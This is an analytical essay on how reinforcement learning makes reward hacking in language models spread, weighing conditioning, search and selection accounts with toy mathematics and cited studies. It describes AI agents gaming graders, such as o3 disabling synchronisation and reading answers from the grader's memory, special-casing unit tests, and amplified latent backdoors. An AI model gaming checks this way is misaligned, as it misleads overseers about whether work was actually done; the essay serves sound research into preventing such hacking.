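Exact conditioning multiplies the probabilities of two equally rewarded outputs by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays the same for any value of β. Both before and after conditioning, there is one successful hack for every 200 honest solutions on the easy task, and there are 100 for every honest solution on the hard task.

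Researchers could test this by sampling a model many times on one task, before and after reinforcement learning, and counting the successful hacks and honest solutions each time. If the ratio of hacks to honest solutions rises from 1:200 to 50:1, training did something other than condition on passing that task. The model need not have discovered anything during training, because it was already producing the hack beforehand.

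The test needs many samples when behaviours are rare. Seeing ten hacks on the easy task would take about 100,000 samples, and seeing ten honest solutions on the hard task would take about ten million. The rewards also have to be equal. If the developer adds a small bonus for short answers, and hacks are shorter than repairs, the ratio will shift towards hacks even under exact conditioning.

There are good reasons to expect real training to fail this test. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that a pass/fail reward does not depend on how a model divides its probability among the outputs that pass. Only the KL penalty favours the original ratio, and the identity above shows how strongly. A model that always hacks on the easy task, using the hacks in their original proportions, has a divergence of log 201, or 5.3, from the optimum. At DeepSeek's β of 0.001, it would score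 about 0.005 below the best possible, when a pass is worth 1. Random variation in training could easily outweigh a difference that small. *ARMOR* (2026) describes the same weakness, noting that a model can collapse onto a few shortcuts without incurring a high KL penalty if the reference model already contains them.

Hubinger and colleagues recognised a problem for their own hypothesis. Models trained by reinforcement learning often settle on one high-scoring policy and stop exploring others that may be just as good, which shouldn't happen in the limit that Korbak and colleagues describe.

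Some evidence suggests that training still stays fairly close to the conditional distribution. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a small network on images of handwritten digits, accepting any odd answer for an odd digit and any even answer for an even one. Each image therefore had several equally good answers, like a task that allows both hacks and repairs. The KL divergence between the original and trained networks on the digits closely predicted how much the network forgot about an unrelated task, classifying pictures of clothing.

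Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised training on an arbitrary set of correct labels, but more than supervised training on the correct labels closest to the network's original preferences. Reinforcement learning therefore probably moved the network somewhat further than exact conditioning would have. Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that policy-gradient training converges to the closest solution, even without a KL penalty, under idealised conditions that include a convexity assumption neural networks generally don't satisfy.

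One reason to expect training to approximate conditioning is that REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, amounts to a model imitating its own successes. According to *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026), REINFORCE is equivalent to updating the model one step towards its successful outputs, sampling from the updated model, and repeating.

### Conditioning on a kind of author

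OpenAI's frontier run is hard to reconcile with the version of the view presented so far. Two hacks spread until they affected nearly all the training environments. Some of those environments presumably contained tasks that the agent could often solve honestly, and under this view hacks should have stayed rare on those tasks.

A different version of the view conditions on who is writing. A blog post, *alignment and control* (2025), gives a schematic formula in which a pretrained model averages over personas. Written as a sum, it is

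p(output | prompt) = Σ p(persona | prompt) · p(output | prompt, persona)

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant that users talk to. In their view, each training example is evidence about that character. It makes the kinds of character who would have written such an output more probable and other kinds less probable.

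Imagine just two kinds of author. An honest solver passes 70% of tasks, while a cheater always passes by hacking. The cheater starts at odds of 1 to 10,000. Each pass multiplies the odds in the cheater's favour by 1/0.7, or about 1.43, so after n passes they are

(1/10,000) × (1/0.7)ⁿ

The odds are even after about 26 tasks, and after 52 the cheater is ahead by more than 10,000 to 1. The number of tasks needed to reach even odds depends on how often honest work succeeds. It is four if the honest solver passes 10% of the time and more than 900 if it passes 99% of the time.

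Unlike in the earlier version, the tasks share an author. On a fresh task of the same difficulty, the original model produces about one hack for every 7,000 honest passes. After 26 tasks, it produces about three hacks for every two honest passes. This result clearly fails the ratio test, even though every step followed Bayes' rule exactly. Training changed only the probability of each author, not how each author behaves. This version can therefore account for a takeover by hacking like the one OpenAI saw, including its spread to tasks that the model could have solved honestly.

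Marks and colleagues cite experiments that support this view. Training a model to insert security flaws into code in response to ordinary requests also makes it more likely to express a wish to harm people. This broader effect disappears if the prompts in the training data ask for insecure code. The model learns to write much the same code either way, but the code suggests a malicious programmer only when the prompts don't ask for the flaws. In another experiment, training a model to use archaic names for birds led it to say that the United States has 38 states, as a nineteenth-century writer might. These results come from training on fixed examples, so they are less direct evidence about reinforcement learning.

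### Does the author version rule anything out?

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *the persona selection model* objected that the account could have explained the opposite result just as well. Most insecure code comes from careless programmers with no ill intent, so if the model had stayed benign after training on it, supporters could have said that the model had correctly inferred a careless author. The commenter wanted surprising predictions made in advance.

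One of the post's authors replied that the flaws in the data looked deliberate, since the code opened security holes for no apparent reason. They added that the right comparison is with the same model before training, because malicious behaviour can become more common and still be rare. The commenter agreed that the bird names were harder to explain away. The reply is convincing for these experiments, but the objection still applies to reward hacking, where there is no agreed list of possible authors or their starting odds, and someone who chose both after seeing the results could fit almost any curve.

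The author version would make testable predictions if researchers estimated beforehand how often the original model writes as a cheater and how often its honest attempts pass, then calculated how soon hacking should take over. They could also check whether a model that has learned to hack shows other traits of people who cheat. If it hacked constantly but its other behaviour didn't change, that would count against the author version, unless the training prompts had presented hacking as acceptable.

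Marks and colleagues say that an assistant behaving very differently from any person or character in its training data would also be evidence against their model, though they admit that this is often hard to judge. The characters include fictional AIs, so an assistant that behaved like a scheming computer from a novel would still fit their model. The range of characters also grows as the training data includes more text about real AI systems and their hacks.

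Marks and colleagues consider it somewhat too strong to say that fine-tuning is simply conditioning. In one of their tests, a user's message describes a harmless task and a harmful one, leaves the choice to a coin flip, and breaks off before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the message with "heads", which led to the harmless task, 88% of the time and with "tails" 1% of the time. Across many variants, the pretrained model typically gave both results about equal probability. If the model were only predicting text, there would be no obvious reason for a user's coin to favour the assistant, although the assistant's traits may have leaked into everything the model writes. Marks and colleagues expect that much more reinforcement learning could weaken their account, but they had not noticed this happening during 2025.

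*Conditioning Predictive Models* describes two ways training could produce something other than a conditioned predictor. To predict people, a model needs some machinery for pursuing goals, and training might repurpose that machinery to choose the model's own outputs. Or the right condition might be so complicated to represent that training more easily produces an agent that has a simple goal and works out for itself what will earn reward.

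### Many conditions fit the same reward

Even if training always conditions a model of human text, the reward may not determine what the model is conditioned on. Hubinger and colleagues note that training for helpfulness could select "this is a very helpful AI" or "this is an AI pretending to be helpful", since both fit the same high scores. The condition is obvious when the reward is for pictures containing a cat, but a reward for beauty could select beautiful scenes or whatever flatters the person judging them.

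Code that passes unit tests could have been written by a careful programmer, a programmer who will do anything to make the errors go away, or an AI that studies its grader. These authors would behave most differently on tasks where the tests are wrong or the grader is exposed, so a training set with few such tasks would hardly distinguish between them. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes the related point that training constrains a model's motives less than its actions. So two models with the same hack rate in training could behave quite differently afterwards, and both would be consistent with the conditioning view.

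### What the view predicts

This view predicts that hacks will resemble things people do, both in their methods and in the surrounding behaviour, such as trying honestly first and giving up in frustration. This is the easiest prediction to satisfy because people have done so many things, so a hack built from ordinary programming techniques hardly tests it. A better test would be whether models produce a strategy that no plausible human author would write, even with full knowledge of the grader.

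This view also predicts that the hack should be present in the prior. Taken literally, the formula excludes only outputs with a probability of exactly zero, which language models practically never assign. At a β of 0.001, the reward for a pass can offset a KL penalty of up to 1,000, which is enough to favor a hack with a prior probability of one in 10⁴³⁴. In the author version, a cheater who started at odds of one to 10³⁰ would reach even odds after 194 tasks. Real training can't make such updates, because a hack that unlikely would never appear in a rollout and so would never earn a reward. The prediction therefore has to be that a hack that takes over should turn up if researchers sample the starting model enough times, and that removing the model's knowledge of the hack should make a takeover less likely.

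Hacks should dominate on tasks the model rarely solves honestly. In the task-by-task version, this happens when honest attempts succeed less often than hacks. The author version adds that including hard tasks in training should increase hacking on easy ones, because hard tasks give the cheater more of an advantage. Researchers could compare the two versions by training one copy of a model on easy tasks alone and another on a mix of easy and hard tasks, then measuring how often each hacks on the easy tasks.

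Finally, hacking should become less common as the penalty β rises, most sharply for hacks that were least likely at the start. The task-by-task version also implies that honest solutions to the same task become rarer in the same proportion. If a higher β removed the hacks from a task but left honest solutions as common as before, exact conditioning on a pass could not explain the result.

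## The view that reinforcement learning searches beyond human text

On the search view, the route that training takes greatly affects the result, because each update changes what the model will try next. A long run may therefore arrive at strategies that nobody could have found by sampling the starting model. Under exact conditioning, the route has no effect because the prior and the grader together determine the result.

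### The case for search

METR argues briefly in its post on o3 that "RL finds and reinforces strategies that receive high reward" and that hacking is an effective way to get reward. Training reinforces these strategies whether or not a person would have used them. But METR does not say here where the strategies come from, so someone who holds the conditioning view could agree and add that training finds them in the prior.

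*DeepSeek-R1* argues that copying human reasoning limits a model to the level of its examples and keeps it from exploring "non-human-like reasoning pathways". People often leave their checking and second thoughts out of written solutions, so a model that imitates those solutions may not learn to check its work. R1-Zero's reasoning grew longer and included more verification, although DeepSeek rewarded only correct answers and the right format. An appendix calls this exploration "independent of human priors", but that can't be literally true, because the model first learned from web pages and books.

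The most direct challenge to the conditioning view comes from *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which describes an open-source training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University. The team trained a base model on competition mathematics and reports that reinforcement learning strengthened existing patterns but also produced "entirely new modes of reasoning that were initially absent". Their example is reflection. Early in training the model almost never went back over its steps, but later it would break off a geometry solution to rethink an angle. This looks more like a rare habit that became common, because the early model did reflect, if very rarely, and people write "wait, that can't be right" when they work through problems in public.

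Language mixing may be a better example. R1-Zero occasionally combined English and Chinese in a single chain of thought. When DeepSeek rewarded the later R1 model for keeping to one language, its performance fell slightly. The mixing had therefore probably helped a little, even though few people write mathematics that way. But bilingual people switch languages mid-sentence, and DeepSeek suspects the mixing came from pretraining data that was mostly in those two languages.

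### Three senses of "outside the prior"

The search view doesn't depend on a strategy being outside the prior in the sense of having a probability of exactly zero. This practically never happens, because language models compute probabilities with a softmax, a function that turns any set of finite scores into positive numbers that add up to one. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that every finite output therefore has some chance of appearing. Developers can create zeros when they sample. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes using top-p sampling in training, which excludes the least likely tokens at each point. Even then, an excluded token can return if other updates make it more likely.

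A strategy could also be too unlikely to turn up in practice. If it has probability s in each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

so what counts as too unlikely depends on n. Take a hack with a one-in-a-million chance. Researchers who drew 16,384 samples, the most that Wu and colleagues used, would have a 1.6% chance of seeing it. A training run as long as R1-Zero's, with its 5.3 million rollouts, would have a 99.5% chance. The hack could therefore be missing from a careful study of the base model and still appear in training, simply because training takes more samples. This advantage applies only to hacks that work on many tasks. R1-Zero attempted each question about 26 times on average, so for a trick that works on a single question, the researchers would have much the larger sample.

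Finally, a model could reach some strategies only by building on steps it learned earlier. At first, such a strategy might be too unlikely for even a very long run to produce, but it could become likely once training has reinforced its parts.

The search view depends on this last sense. Training can't reward a strategy that never appears in a rollout, so earlier updates must make it more likely. This could happen if training rewards parts of the strategy, or if it rewards similar behaviour and the resulting weight changes also make the strategy more likely.

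### One leap or three steps

Suppose a hack has three parts, and the model includes each part in one attempt in 1,000, independently of the others. All three would then occur together in one attempt in a billion, and the complete hack would have about a 0.5% chance of appearing at all in a run as long as R1-Zero's.

Now suppose one task rewards the first part alone, and training makes that part routine. Another task then rewards adding the second part, and a third rewards adding the last. Each part takes about 1,000 attempts to appear, so the total is about 3,000. In general, a hack with m parts, each of probability p, takes about 1/pᵐ attempts if all the parts must appear at once, and about m/p if training can add them one at a time.

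The figure of 3,000 is too low because a single reward does not make a behaviour routine. GRPO also clips its updates, so it stops raising a token's probability once that probability has risen by a set proportion. In an example from Yu and colleagues, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 under the usual setting before the model generates new rollouts. If each rewarded appearance raises a part's probability by a fifth, the waits between appearances are about 1,000 attempts, then 833, then 694 and so on, adding up to about 6,000 attempts per part, or 18,000 for the whole hack. A billion attempts is still more than 50,000 times as many. DeepSeek used a much looser clip in R1's first stage of reinforcement learning, which in principle let a token become eleven times as likely before the next rollouts.

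The assumption that the parts are independent favours the search view, because a model that has started to attack its grader is probably more likely to take the next step. If the first part has a probability of 1 in 1,000 but each of the other two then follows one time in ten, the complete hack appears once in 100,000 attempts. A run of R1-Zero's length would produce it about 53 times without any staged learning.

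Staged search can also reach the same result as exact conditioning. If the hack is the only way to pass a task, conditioning on a pass gives it all the probability, however unlikely it was before. The two views then differ only over whether anyone could have found the hack by sampling the base model. If the task also has an honest solution, they differ about the outcome too. With a prior probability of 2% for honest solutions, exact conditioning would leave one hack for every 20 million honest solutions, so if the hack became dominant, the result would clearly fail the ratio test.

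### Whether the grader pays for partial steps

One objection is that outcome-based reward gives no credit for an unfinished hack. If a task requires all three parts, a rollout with only two of them scores zero. When every rollout in a group fails, none of them affects training, and Yu and colleagues replace such groups with more useful ones. When another rollout in the group passes without hacking, the unfinished hack gets a negative advantage and becomes less likely. On that task alone, the model would still need about a billion attempts to complete the hack.

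But a training run includes many tasks, and easier ones may reward the parts of a hack separately. In the GPU speed task, o3 disabled synchronisation and took the answer from the grader's memory. The first trick alone would beat a grader that only measured time, and the second would beat one that only checked the result. A model that had learned both tricks could combine them against a grader that checked both time and result. Tasks solved honestly could also teach some of the parts, since debugging often involves reading the call stack. Nobody has shown that o3 learned this way from OpenAI's training tasks.

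Some evidence suggests that training on easier problems helps a model solve harder ones. *Magistral* (2025), from the French company Mistral, describes using an existing model to select mathematics problems for training. The model attempted each problem 16 times, and Mistral discarded those it never solved or solved too easily. Mistral then trained a second model on the remaining problems with reinforcement learning and used it to grade the entire collection again. Mistral considered this second pass crucial because the first model would probably have caused many hard problems to be discarded as unsolvable. This fits the staged account, but the second grader was a different model, so its training may not explain all of the improvement. The problems also required legitimate mathematical solutions, so the result is not direct evidence about reward hacking.

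DeepSeek builds up difficulty more directly. For some of the training tasks behind V3.2, an AI agent proposed a simple problem with a program to check the answer, then made the problem harder in steps. DeepSeek kept only tasks that its model passed at least once in 100 attempts. This filter removes tasks that would require a very long search for a first success, which limits how far training can take the model beyond what it can already do. The filter also counts passes regardless of how the model got them, so a task that the model could pass only by hacking might be kept.

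An agent can also make progress within a single rollout, because it gets error messages long before it gets a reward. When o3's first replacement for a grading function failed, it worked out why and wrote another. If each error helps the agent find the next fix, it doesn't have to find all three parts of a hack at once by luck. Yu and colleagues observe that longer responses give a model more room to explore, so training can sample and gradually reinforce more complex behaviour. Progress within a rollout is limited evidence for the search view, though, because persistent debugging is a human skill that the model could have learned in pretraining.

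### The KL penalty in published recipes

The mathematics of the conditioning view assumes a KL penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. Developers of reasoning models have mostly weakened or removed this penalty.

DeepSeek weakened the KL penalty for R1-Zero by setting β to 0.001 and replacing the reference model every 400 steps. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that a model can move far from its original reference over thousands of steps, and that updating the reference balances exploration against stability. The run had 26 stretches of 400 steps. If each stretch reached its own optimum, the combined result would match a single run with β divided by 26, or about 0.00004. This would still preserve the ratio between the probabilities of equally rewarded outputs. But if that ratio drifted by accident during one stretch, the next reference model would include the drift, and the penalty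 would no longer correct it.

Yu and colleagues removed the penalty. They consider it appropriate for training on human preferences, where the model should stay close to the original, but unnecessary for long reasoning, where the model can move far away. Mistral also removed it, because the model "diverges substantially regardless" and storing a reference copy uses computing power. *MiMo* (2025), on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes the removal as releasing the model's full potential without making training unstable. Ettinger and colleagues likewise wanted less restricted updates for Olmo 3. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a recipe for science and mathematics problems, removed the penalty because the two GPUs could not hold both the model and its reference copy.

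Other work kept the penalty, including *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), which applies the R1-Zero approach to a range of open base models, and Nvidia's ProRL, which periodically resets the reference model. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that the best penalty strength varies by subject and that mathematics can benefit from a weak penalty or none.

Removing the penalty can also destabilise training. In small experiments with models trained from scratch, *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) found that GRPO collapsed without a penalty when the only reward came at the end of a task. However, the penalty in those experiments measured distance from the model that had produced the latest rollouts, so it stabilised training without tying the model to a human-text prior.

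Even training that keeps the penalty may not optimize for the exact Bayesian result. GRPO estimates the KL divergence from sampled tokens, and the usual way of using that estimate in training gives biased gradients, as *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) and *DeepSeek-V3.2* explain. The error is worst for tokens that have become much less likely than in the reference model. R1-Zero's training used this form of the penalty.

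Yu and colleagues complain that OpenAI concealed the key details of how it trained o1. So outsiders do not know whether some of the models with the best-known hacks were trained with a penalty.

### Many optimal models when β is zero

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* notes that exactly one distribution is optimal when β is positive. When β is zero and the reward is pass/fail, J is the pass rate, so every model that always passes is optimal. Such a model might always solve the task honestly, always hack, or do any mixture of the two. The prior conditioned on a pass is only one of infinitely many distributions with a perfect score, and the path of training determines which one the model reaches.

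A very simple model shows how the path matters. Suppose the model chooses between an honest solution, a hack and a failed attempt, and each has its own adjustable score that the softmax turns into a probability. For a strategy i that passes, with probability πᵢ, the gradient is

∂J/∂(score of i) = πᵢ (1 − J)

A strategy that is 200 times as common therefore gains score 200 times as fast. Without a penalty, training in this simple model widens the gap between the more common successful strategy and the less common one. On the easy task from the previous section, where the model starts with one successful hack for every 200 honest solutions, hacks would become even rarer relative to honest solutions. On the hard task, where hacks start out 100 times as common as honest solutions, that ratio would grow.

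*Distributional Biases in Post-Training* (2025) reaches a related result for a simplified mathematical model of reasoning. Under its assumptions, training without KL regularisation makes the model less likely to solve a problem in a given number of attempts than training with it. Removing this regularisation therefore lets a model move away from its prior but doesn't make it explore. A rare hack would need some other advantage to become dominant, such as working on thousands of tasks when each honest solution works on only one.

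### How far training moves a model in practice

Defenders of the conditioning view can reply that training stays close to its starting point even without a penalty, because the model learns from its own outputs. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, using GRPO with no KL penalty. The model's scores on unrelated benchmarks hardly changed, while supervised fine-tuning generally improved performance on the new task but substantially weakened old abilities. On the science questions, they also tried a method that learns only from the model's successful attempts. It moved the model about as little as GRPO did, which suggests that learning from its own outputs is what keeps the model close to its starting point.

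Shenfeld and colleagues' proof that training reaches the closest solution treats training as a series of exact projections. Ordinary gradient steps do not necessarily preserve the ratio between successful strategies, as the three-way example shows. The researchers also say they do not know whether their findings hold for frontier models.

The reply is strongest for short runs. If the usual clipping limits the rise in a token's probability to a fifth of its current value per round of rollouts, a token that starts at one in a million needs at least 76 rounds to become near-certain. R1-Zero's run had about 650 rounds.

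DeepSeek, Mistral and the DAPO team all say that their models can move far from where they started. This need not contradict the reply, because the KL divergence of a whole output adds up over its tokens. An average divergence of 0.01 nats per token comes to 100 nats over 10,000 tokens, whereas turning a one-in-a-billion hack into a certainty requires only about 20.7. A model could therefore move far just by learning to write long, self-checking reasoning, without using any unfamiliar strategies. It could also acquire a new hack with little visible effect on the total.

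### Predictions about new hacks, seeding and training compute

If the search view is right, long training runs should eventually produce hacks that no person has described or would plausibly use. This is hard to verify for any single hack, since someone may have described it in an obscure place. Comparing saved copies of the model from different points in training would be more informative. If the search happens in stages, the parts of a complex hack should become common before the complete hack appears.

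Models should also need little seeding, which means giving them knowledge or examples of a hack before reinforcement learning. Suppose that reading about a three-part hack makes a model ten times as likely to try each part. This cuts the number of attempts needed by a factor of 1,000 if the model has to find all three parts at once, but only by a factor of ten if it can learn them one at a time. Removing descriptions of hacks from the pretraining data should therefore delay a model that can learn a hack in parts, but not prevent it from finding the hack.

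On this view, hacks should become more numerous and more elaborate as developers use more computing power to train the same model. OpenAI's researchers had that impression of their own agents, but a hack that the starting model could already produce would also take time to spread. A cleaner experiment would train two copies of a model for the same length of time on tasks that only the complete hack can beat, and give one copy additional tasks that reward the hack's parts separately. If only that copy learned the complete hack, staged search would be the likely explanation. If both learned it at about the same time, the starting model could probably already produce it.

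## The view that training selects among traits the model already shows

A hack that the starting model can already produce may stay rare throughout training or become dominant. According to the selection view, the outcome depends on how common the hack is at the start, how much more reward it earns than other behaviour, and how well it transfers, meaning how much learning it on one task makes it more likely on others. The view borrows its mathematics from population genetics, which uses similar quantities to predict whether a gene will spread. The traits can be hacks, harmless habits such as switching languages, or patterns of reasoning such as thinking about the grader.

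Reinforcement learning can make a rare trait common. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Zhang (2026) planted in two models a habit of calling an outside program that always had the right answer. The models called it at most 0.2% of the time before reinforcement learning and 40–98% of the time afterwards on inputs like those in training, because calling it earned more reward than their own attempts.

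### The replicator equation

Let xᵢ be the share of a model's attempts that use strategy i, and fᵢ the average reward that the strategy earns. The average reward over all attempts is f̄ = Σ xⱼ fⱼ. The replicator equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection, is

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (fᵢ − f̄)

A strategy spreads if it earns more reward than average and shrinks if it earns less. Its growth is also proportional to its current share, so a strategy that starts at exactly zero stays at zero. *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) notes that simple theoretical models of reinforcement learning converge on these dynamics.

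Dividing both sides by xᵢ gives the growth rate of log xᵢ. If we subtract the same expression for another strategy j, the average reward cancels:

d/dt log(xᵢ/xⱼ) = fᵢ − fⱼ

When two strategies earn the same reward, the right-hand side is zero and the ratio between them never changes. A model that starts with one successful hack for every 200 honest solutions will still have that ratio at the end of training. Exact conditioning has the same property, because the two have the same mathematical form. The solution of the replicator equation is

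xᵢ(t) = xᵢ(0) · exp(fᵢ t) / Z

which is the Bayesian optimum with training time t in place of 1/β. A run that followed this equation would pass through the optimum for every strength of KL penalty, from the strongest to the weakest, and would reach the one for DeepSeek's β of 0.001 at t = 1,000.

If the rewards differ, then under the replicator equation the log odds of the higher-reward strategy rise at a constant rate equal to the difference in rewards, however rare the strategy is. Suppose honest work passes 80% of the time and a hack always passes, so the hack's log odds against honest work rise by 0.2 per unit of time. A hack that starts at one in 1,000 becomes as common as honest work after about 35 units, and one that starts at one in 10,000 does so after about 46. Making the hack ten times rarer therefore increases the time it takes by only about a third.

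### Why ordinary training favours the commoner strategy

Policy-gradient training doesn't quite follow the replicator equation. In the softmax model from the previous section, training changes the score θᵢ of a strategy with probability πᵢ at the rate

dθᵢ/dt = πᵢ (rᵢ − r̄)

where rᵢ is the strategy's reward and r̄ the average. To reproduce the replicator equation, the score would have to change by rᵢ − r̄ alone. The extra πᵢ is there because a common strategy turns up in more rollouts and so gets more updates. For two strategies with the same reward r, the ratio now changes:

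d/dt log(πᵢ/πⱼ) = (πᵢ − πⱼ)(r − r̄)

The right-hand side is positive whenever strategy i is the more common one and some attempts still score worse than r. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, a post from an AI safety research group, proves that the ratio between two strategies tied for best keeps rising as long as training continues. Geodesic calls this a rich-get-richer effect.

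Once the model passes the earlier easy task 99% of the time, this rule has raised the ratio of honest solutions to hacks from 200:1 to nearly 14,000:1. On the hard task, the ratio of hacks to honest solutions rises from 100:1 to nearly 100,000:1.

Under either rule, a rare hack can't overtake more common honest work on a single task where both earn the same reward. To do so, the hack must earn a higher average reward or also be rewarded on other tasks. This makes the ratio test more informative. If researchers sample a model before and after training and find that the ratio has shifted toward the strategy that was more common at the start, the rich-get-richer effect is enough to explain the shift. If it has shifted toward the rarer one, they should look for a difference in reward, or for other tasks on which the same hack works.

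Chance can also affect which trait wins, because training uses a limited number of rollouts. Geodesic simulated many runs from one starting point, with two equally good strategies that were equally likely at first. Some runs ended up with one strategy and some with the other, and the results varied more when batches were small and updates were large. Whichever strategy happened to appear more often early on was reinforced, which made it appear even more often. A hack taking over one run is therefore weak evidence about what a second run from the same model would do.

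### A hack that always works

Geodesic also modelled a choice between honest work that succeeds 80% of the time and a hack that always succeeds. When the two were equally likely at the start, the model learned to hack. When the hack was much rarer, the model learned honest work first, because honest attempts got nearly all the updates.

That did not last. Once almost every attempt is honest, the average reward is about 0.8, so honest work has hardly any advantage left while the hack's advantage is 0.2. The hack's odds start to rise, but slowly, since their growth rate depends on how often the hack appears. With πₕ for the hack's probability and very few failures from other causes, the softmax rule gives approximately

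dπₕ/dt ≈ 0.4 πₕ²

while the hack is rare. A hack that is ten times rarer at this stage takes about ten times as long to take over, compared with a third longer under the replicator equation. It is also almost invisible for most of that time. Geodesic suggests trying a run that appears to have settled on honest work and then adding more steps, at which point the path veers sharply towards the hack.

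A hack that takes over late in training may therefore have been present all along. The measured hack rate would stay near zero for thousands of steps and then rise rapidly, which could easily be mistaken for the discovery of a new hack. Drawing many samples from early checkpoints would help show whether the hack was already there.

Run length also matters because real training can only reinforce a hack that turns up in a rollout. The AI company Reflection generated over 100 million rollouts in four weeks while training its language model Beam, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). A hack with a one-in-ten-million chance per rollout would appear about ten times in a run of that size, but probably not at all in a run as long as R1-Zero's.

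Reflection also found that Beam's capabilities kept improving as it used more computing power for reinforcement learning, with no sign of a plateau. The toy model holds honest success at 80%, but in a run like Beam's, honest success would keep rising. If it reached 99%, the hack's advantage would shrink from 0.2 to 0.01, and a hack that had not yet spread might have little chance of doing so. Whether a hack takes over can therefore depend on how fast it spreads compared with how fast honest success rises.

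In another of Geodesic's examples, a model may do the task because it wants to help or because it wants the reward, and both motives are rewarded equally in training. The simulated runs looked identical during training whatever the starting mix of motives. On new tasks, where the two motives led to different behaviour, only the run that had started with mostly the helpful motive did well. Geodesic points to an experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues, who fine-tuned starting models to have a mixture of such tendencies and saw similar results after reinforcement learning. Those models were artificial, and Geodesic says its own simulations don't prove the same thing happens in language models. The simulations cover three possible actions on a single task, and their exact dynamics depend on the softmax scores.

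### Traits that hitchhike on success

A trait can also spread without earning any reward itself. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding foxes only for tameness, and within a few generations they also had floppy ears and spotted coats. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) compares this with a similar effect in language models. If a habit happens to be more common in successful rollouts than in failed ones, training will make it more common even though the grader ignores it.

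Training may have indirectly reinforced Claude 3.7 Sonnet's habit of labeling its special cases in comments. Unit tests ignore comments, so nothing would have rewarded the labels directly. But if the special-casing that passed the tests usually came with a label, as it would if the model had learned both from programmers leaving placeholders, training would have made both more common.

To measure hitchhiking, Soubki and colleagues use the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe how the average level of a trait changes between generations. Let s(y) be how strongly an output y shows the trait, and T the average of s over the model's outputs. Let ω(y) be the output's probability after an update divided by its probability before. Then

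ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs]

where the averages use the model's probabilities before the update. The covariance is the selection term, which is positive when the outputs that became more likely show more of the trait. The other term, transmission, covers any change in the trait score of a given output. For traits that anyone can read off the output, it is zero: a function that skips tests still skips them whichever version of the model wrote it.

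The new average of the trait is E[ω(s + Δs)], so the change in the average is E[ωs] − E[s] + E[ωΔs]. Because the new probabilities sum to one, ω averages 1, so E[s] equals E[ω]E[s]. The first two terms are then the covariance of ω and s by definition.

For a trait that an output either has or lacks, the selection term becomes

ΔT = p(1 − p)(ω₁ − ω₀)

where p is the share of outputs with the trait, and ω₁ and ω₀ are the average values of ω for outputs with and without it. Take the easy task again, with hacks in 0.01% of attempts and passes of either kind in 2.01%. Conditioning on a pass makes every passing output about 50 times as likely. So ω₁ is about 50, ω₀ is about 1, and hacking rises by 0.49 percentage points to 0.5%. The same update would have changed a trait that half the outputs had by much more, if the gap between ω₁ and ω₀ were as large as it could be.

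Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on two small models. They trained the first, a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, on four-option multiple-choice arithmetic. The prompt included another person's suggested answer, and the model earned a reward only for choosing the correct answer. They varied how often the suggestion was correct and trained three copies of the model for 100 updates at each setting. Then they measured how much a wrong suggestion could change the model's answer.

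Models trained with suggestions that were correct 10% or 25% of the time learned to ignore them. When the suggestions were correct half the time, one of the three copies learned to follow almost every wrong suggestion, and at 75% and 90%, two of the three did. The change calculated with the Price equation matched the measured change to within 0.016, averaged over the copies.

The copy trained at 50% learned to follow the suggestion, even though doing so would have earned it a reward only about half the time. That is better than guessing but much worse than doing the sums, since copies trained without suggestions learned to get 99% of the test questions right. Presumably the shortcut was easier to pick up before the model could do the arithmetic. More training might have reversed this, as it does in Geodesic's model, where the strategy with the highest reward always wins eventually. But the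 result means that "higher reward" has to refer to what the model can earn at the time, not what it could earn after learning to do the task properly.

The other test used a 2-billion-parameter Qwen base model and grade-school mathematics problems. The traits were 15 features of the network's internal activity. The researchers trained only the layers after the one where they measured these features, so that the transmission term would be zero. Features that were associated with success at the start generally became more active, and those associated with failure became less active, mostly within the first five of 20 updates. The estimated and measured changes had a correlation of 0.98, and the line relating them had a slope of 1.02.

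The Price equation is true by definition for any update, and calculating ω requires the updated model. The close fit therefore shows that researchers can measure selection accurately from a limited number of samples, at least in small models, but not that anyone could have predicted the outcome. Soubki and colleagues describe the equation as a way to account for past changes, and say that forecasting would need further assumptions about how the model and the traits evolve together.

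The equation also can't show whether reinforcement learning selects or searches. If training made a one-in-a-trillion output common, the whole rise would count as selection. Soubki and colleagues' method of estimating the selection term may be more useful here. They draw samples from the model before each update, so a hack too rare to appear in the samples would add nothing to the estimate. If the measured hack rate then rose much faster than the estimate, training would be reinforcing hacks that ordinary sampling had missed.

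### Habits that work on many tasks

The two hacks that dominated OpenAI's training run worked on almost every task. A simple extension of the softmax model shows how much this can matter. Suppose there are 1,000 tasks, each with its own honest solution, and one hack that works on all of them. Learning the hack on one task makes it just as likely on every other task, while learning an honest solution helps only on that task. At the start, 2% of the model's attempts are honest solutions and 0.01% use the hack, and both earn the same reward.

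On each task, the honest solution gets 200 times as many updates as the hack. But the hack gets updates from 1,000 tasks, so its score rises five times as fast. The hack becomes as common as the honest solution when each makes up about 3% of attempts, and its lead grows from then on. On a single task, the same hack would have fallen further behind. With fewer than about 200 tasks, it would fall behind at first, though it might still catch up later if honest solutions took long enough to learn.

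Honest skills also transfer. A model that learns to read error messages carefully will do better on all its programming tasks, so the example exaggerates the hack's advantage. How much it exaggerates depends on how similar the tasks are and how similar their flaws are, and the published accounts of OpenAI's run don't give enough detail to estimate either.

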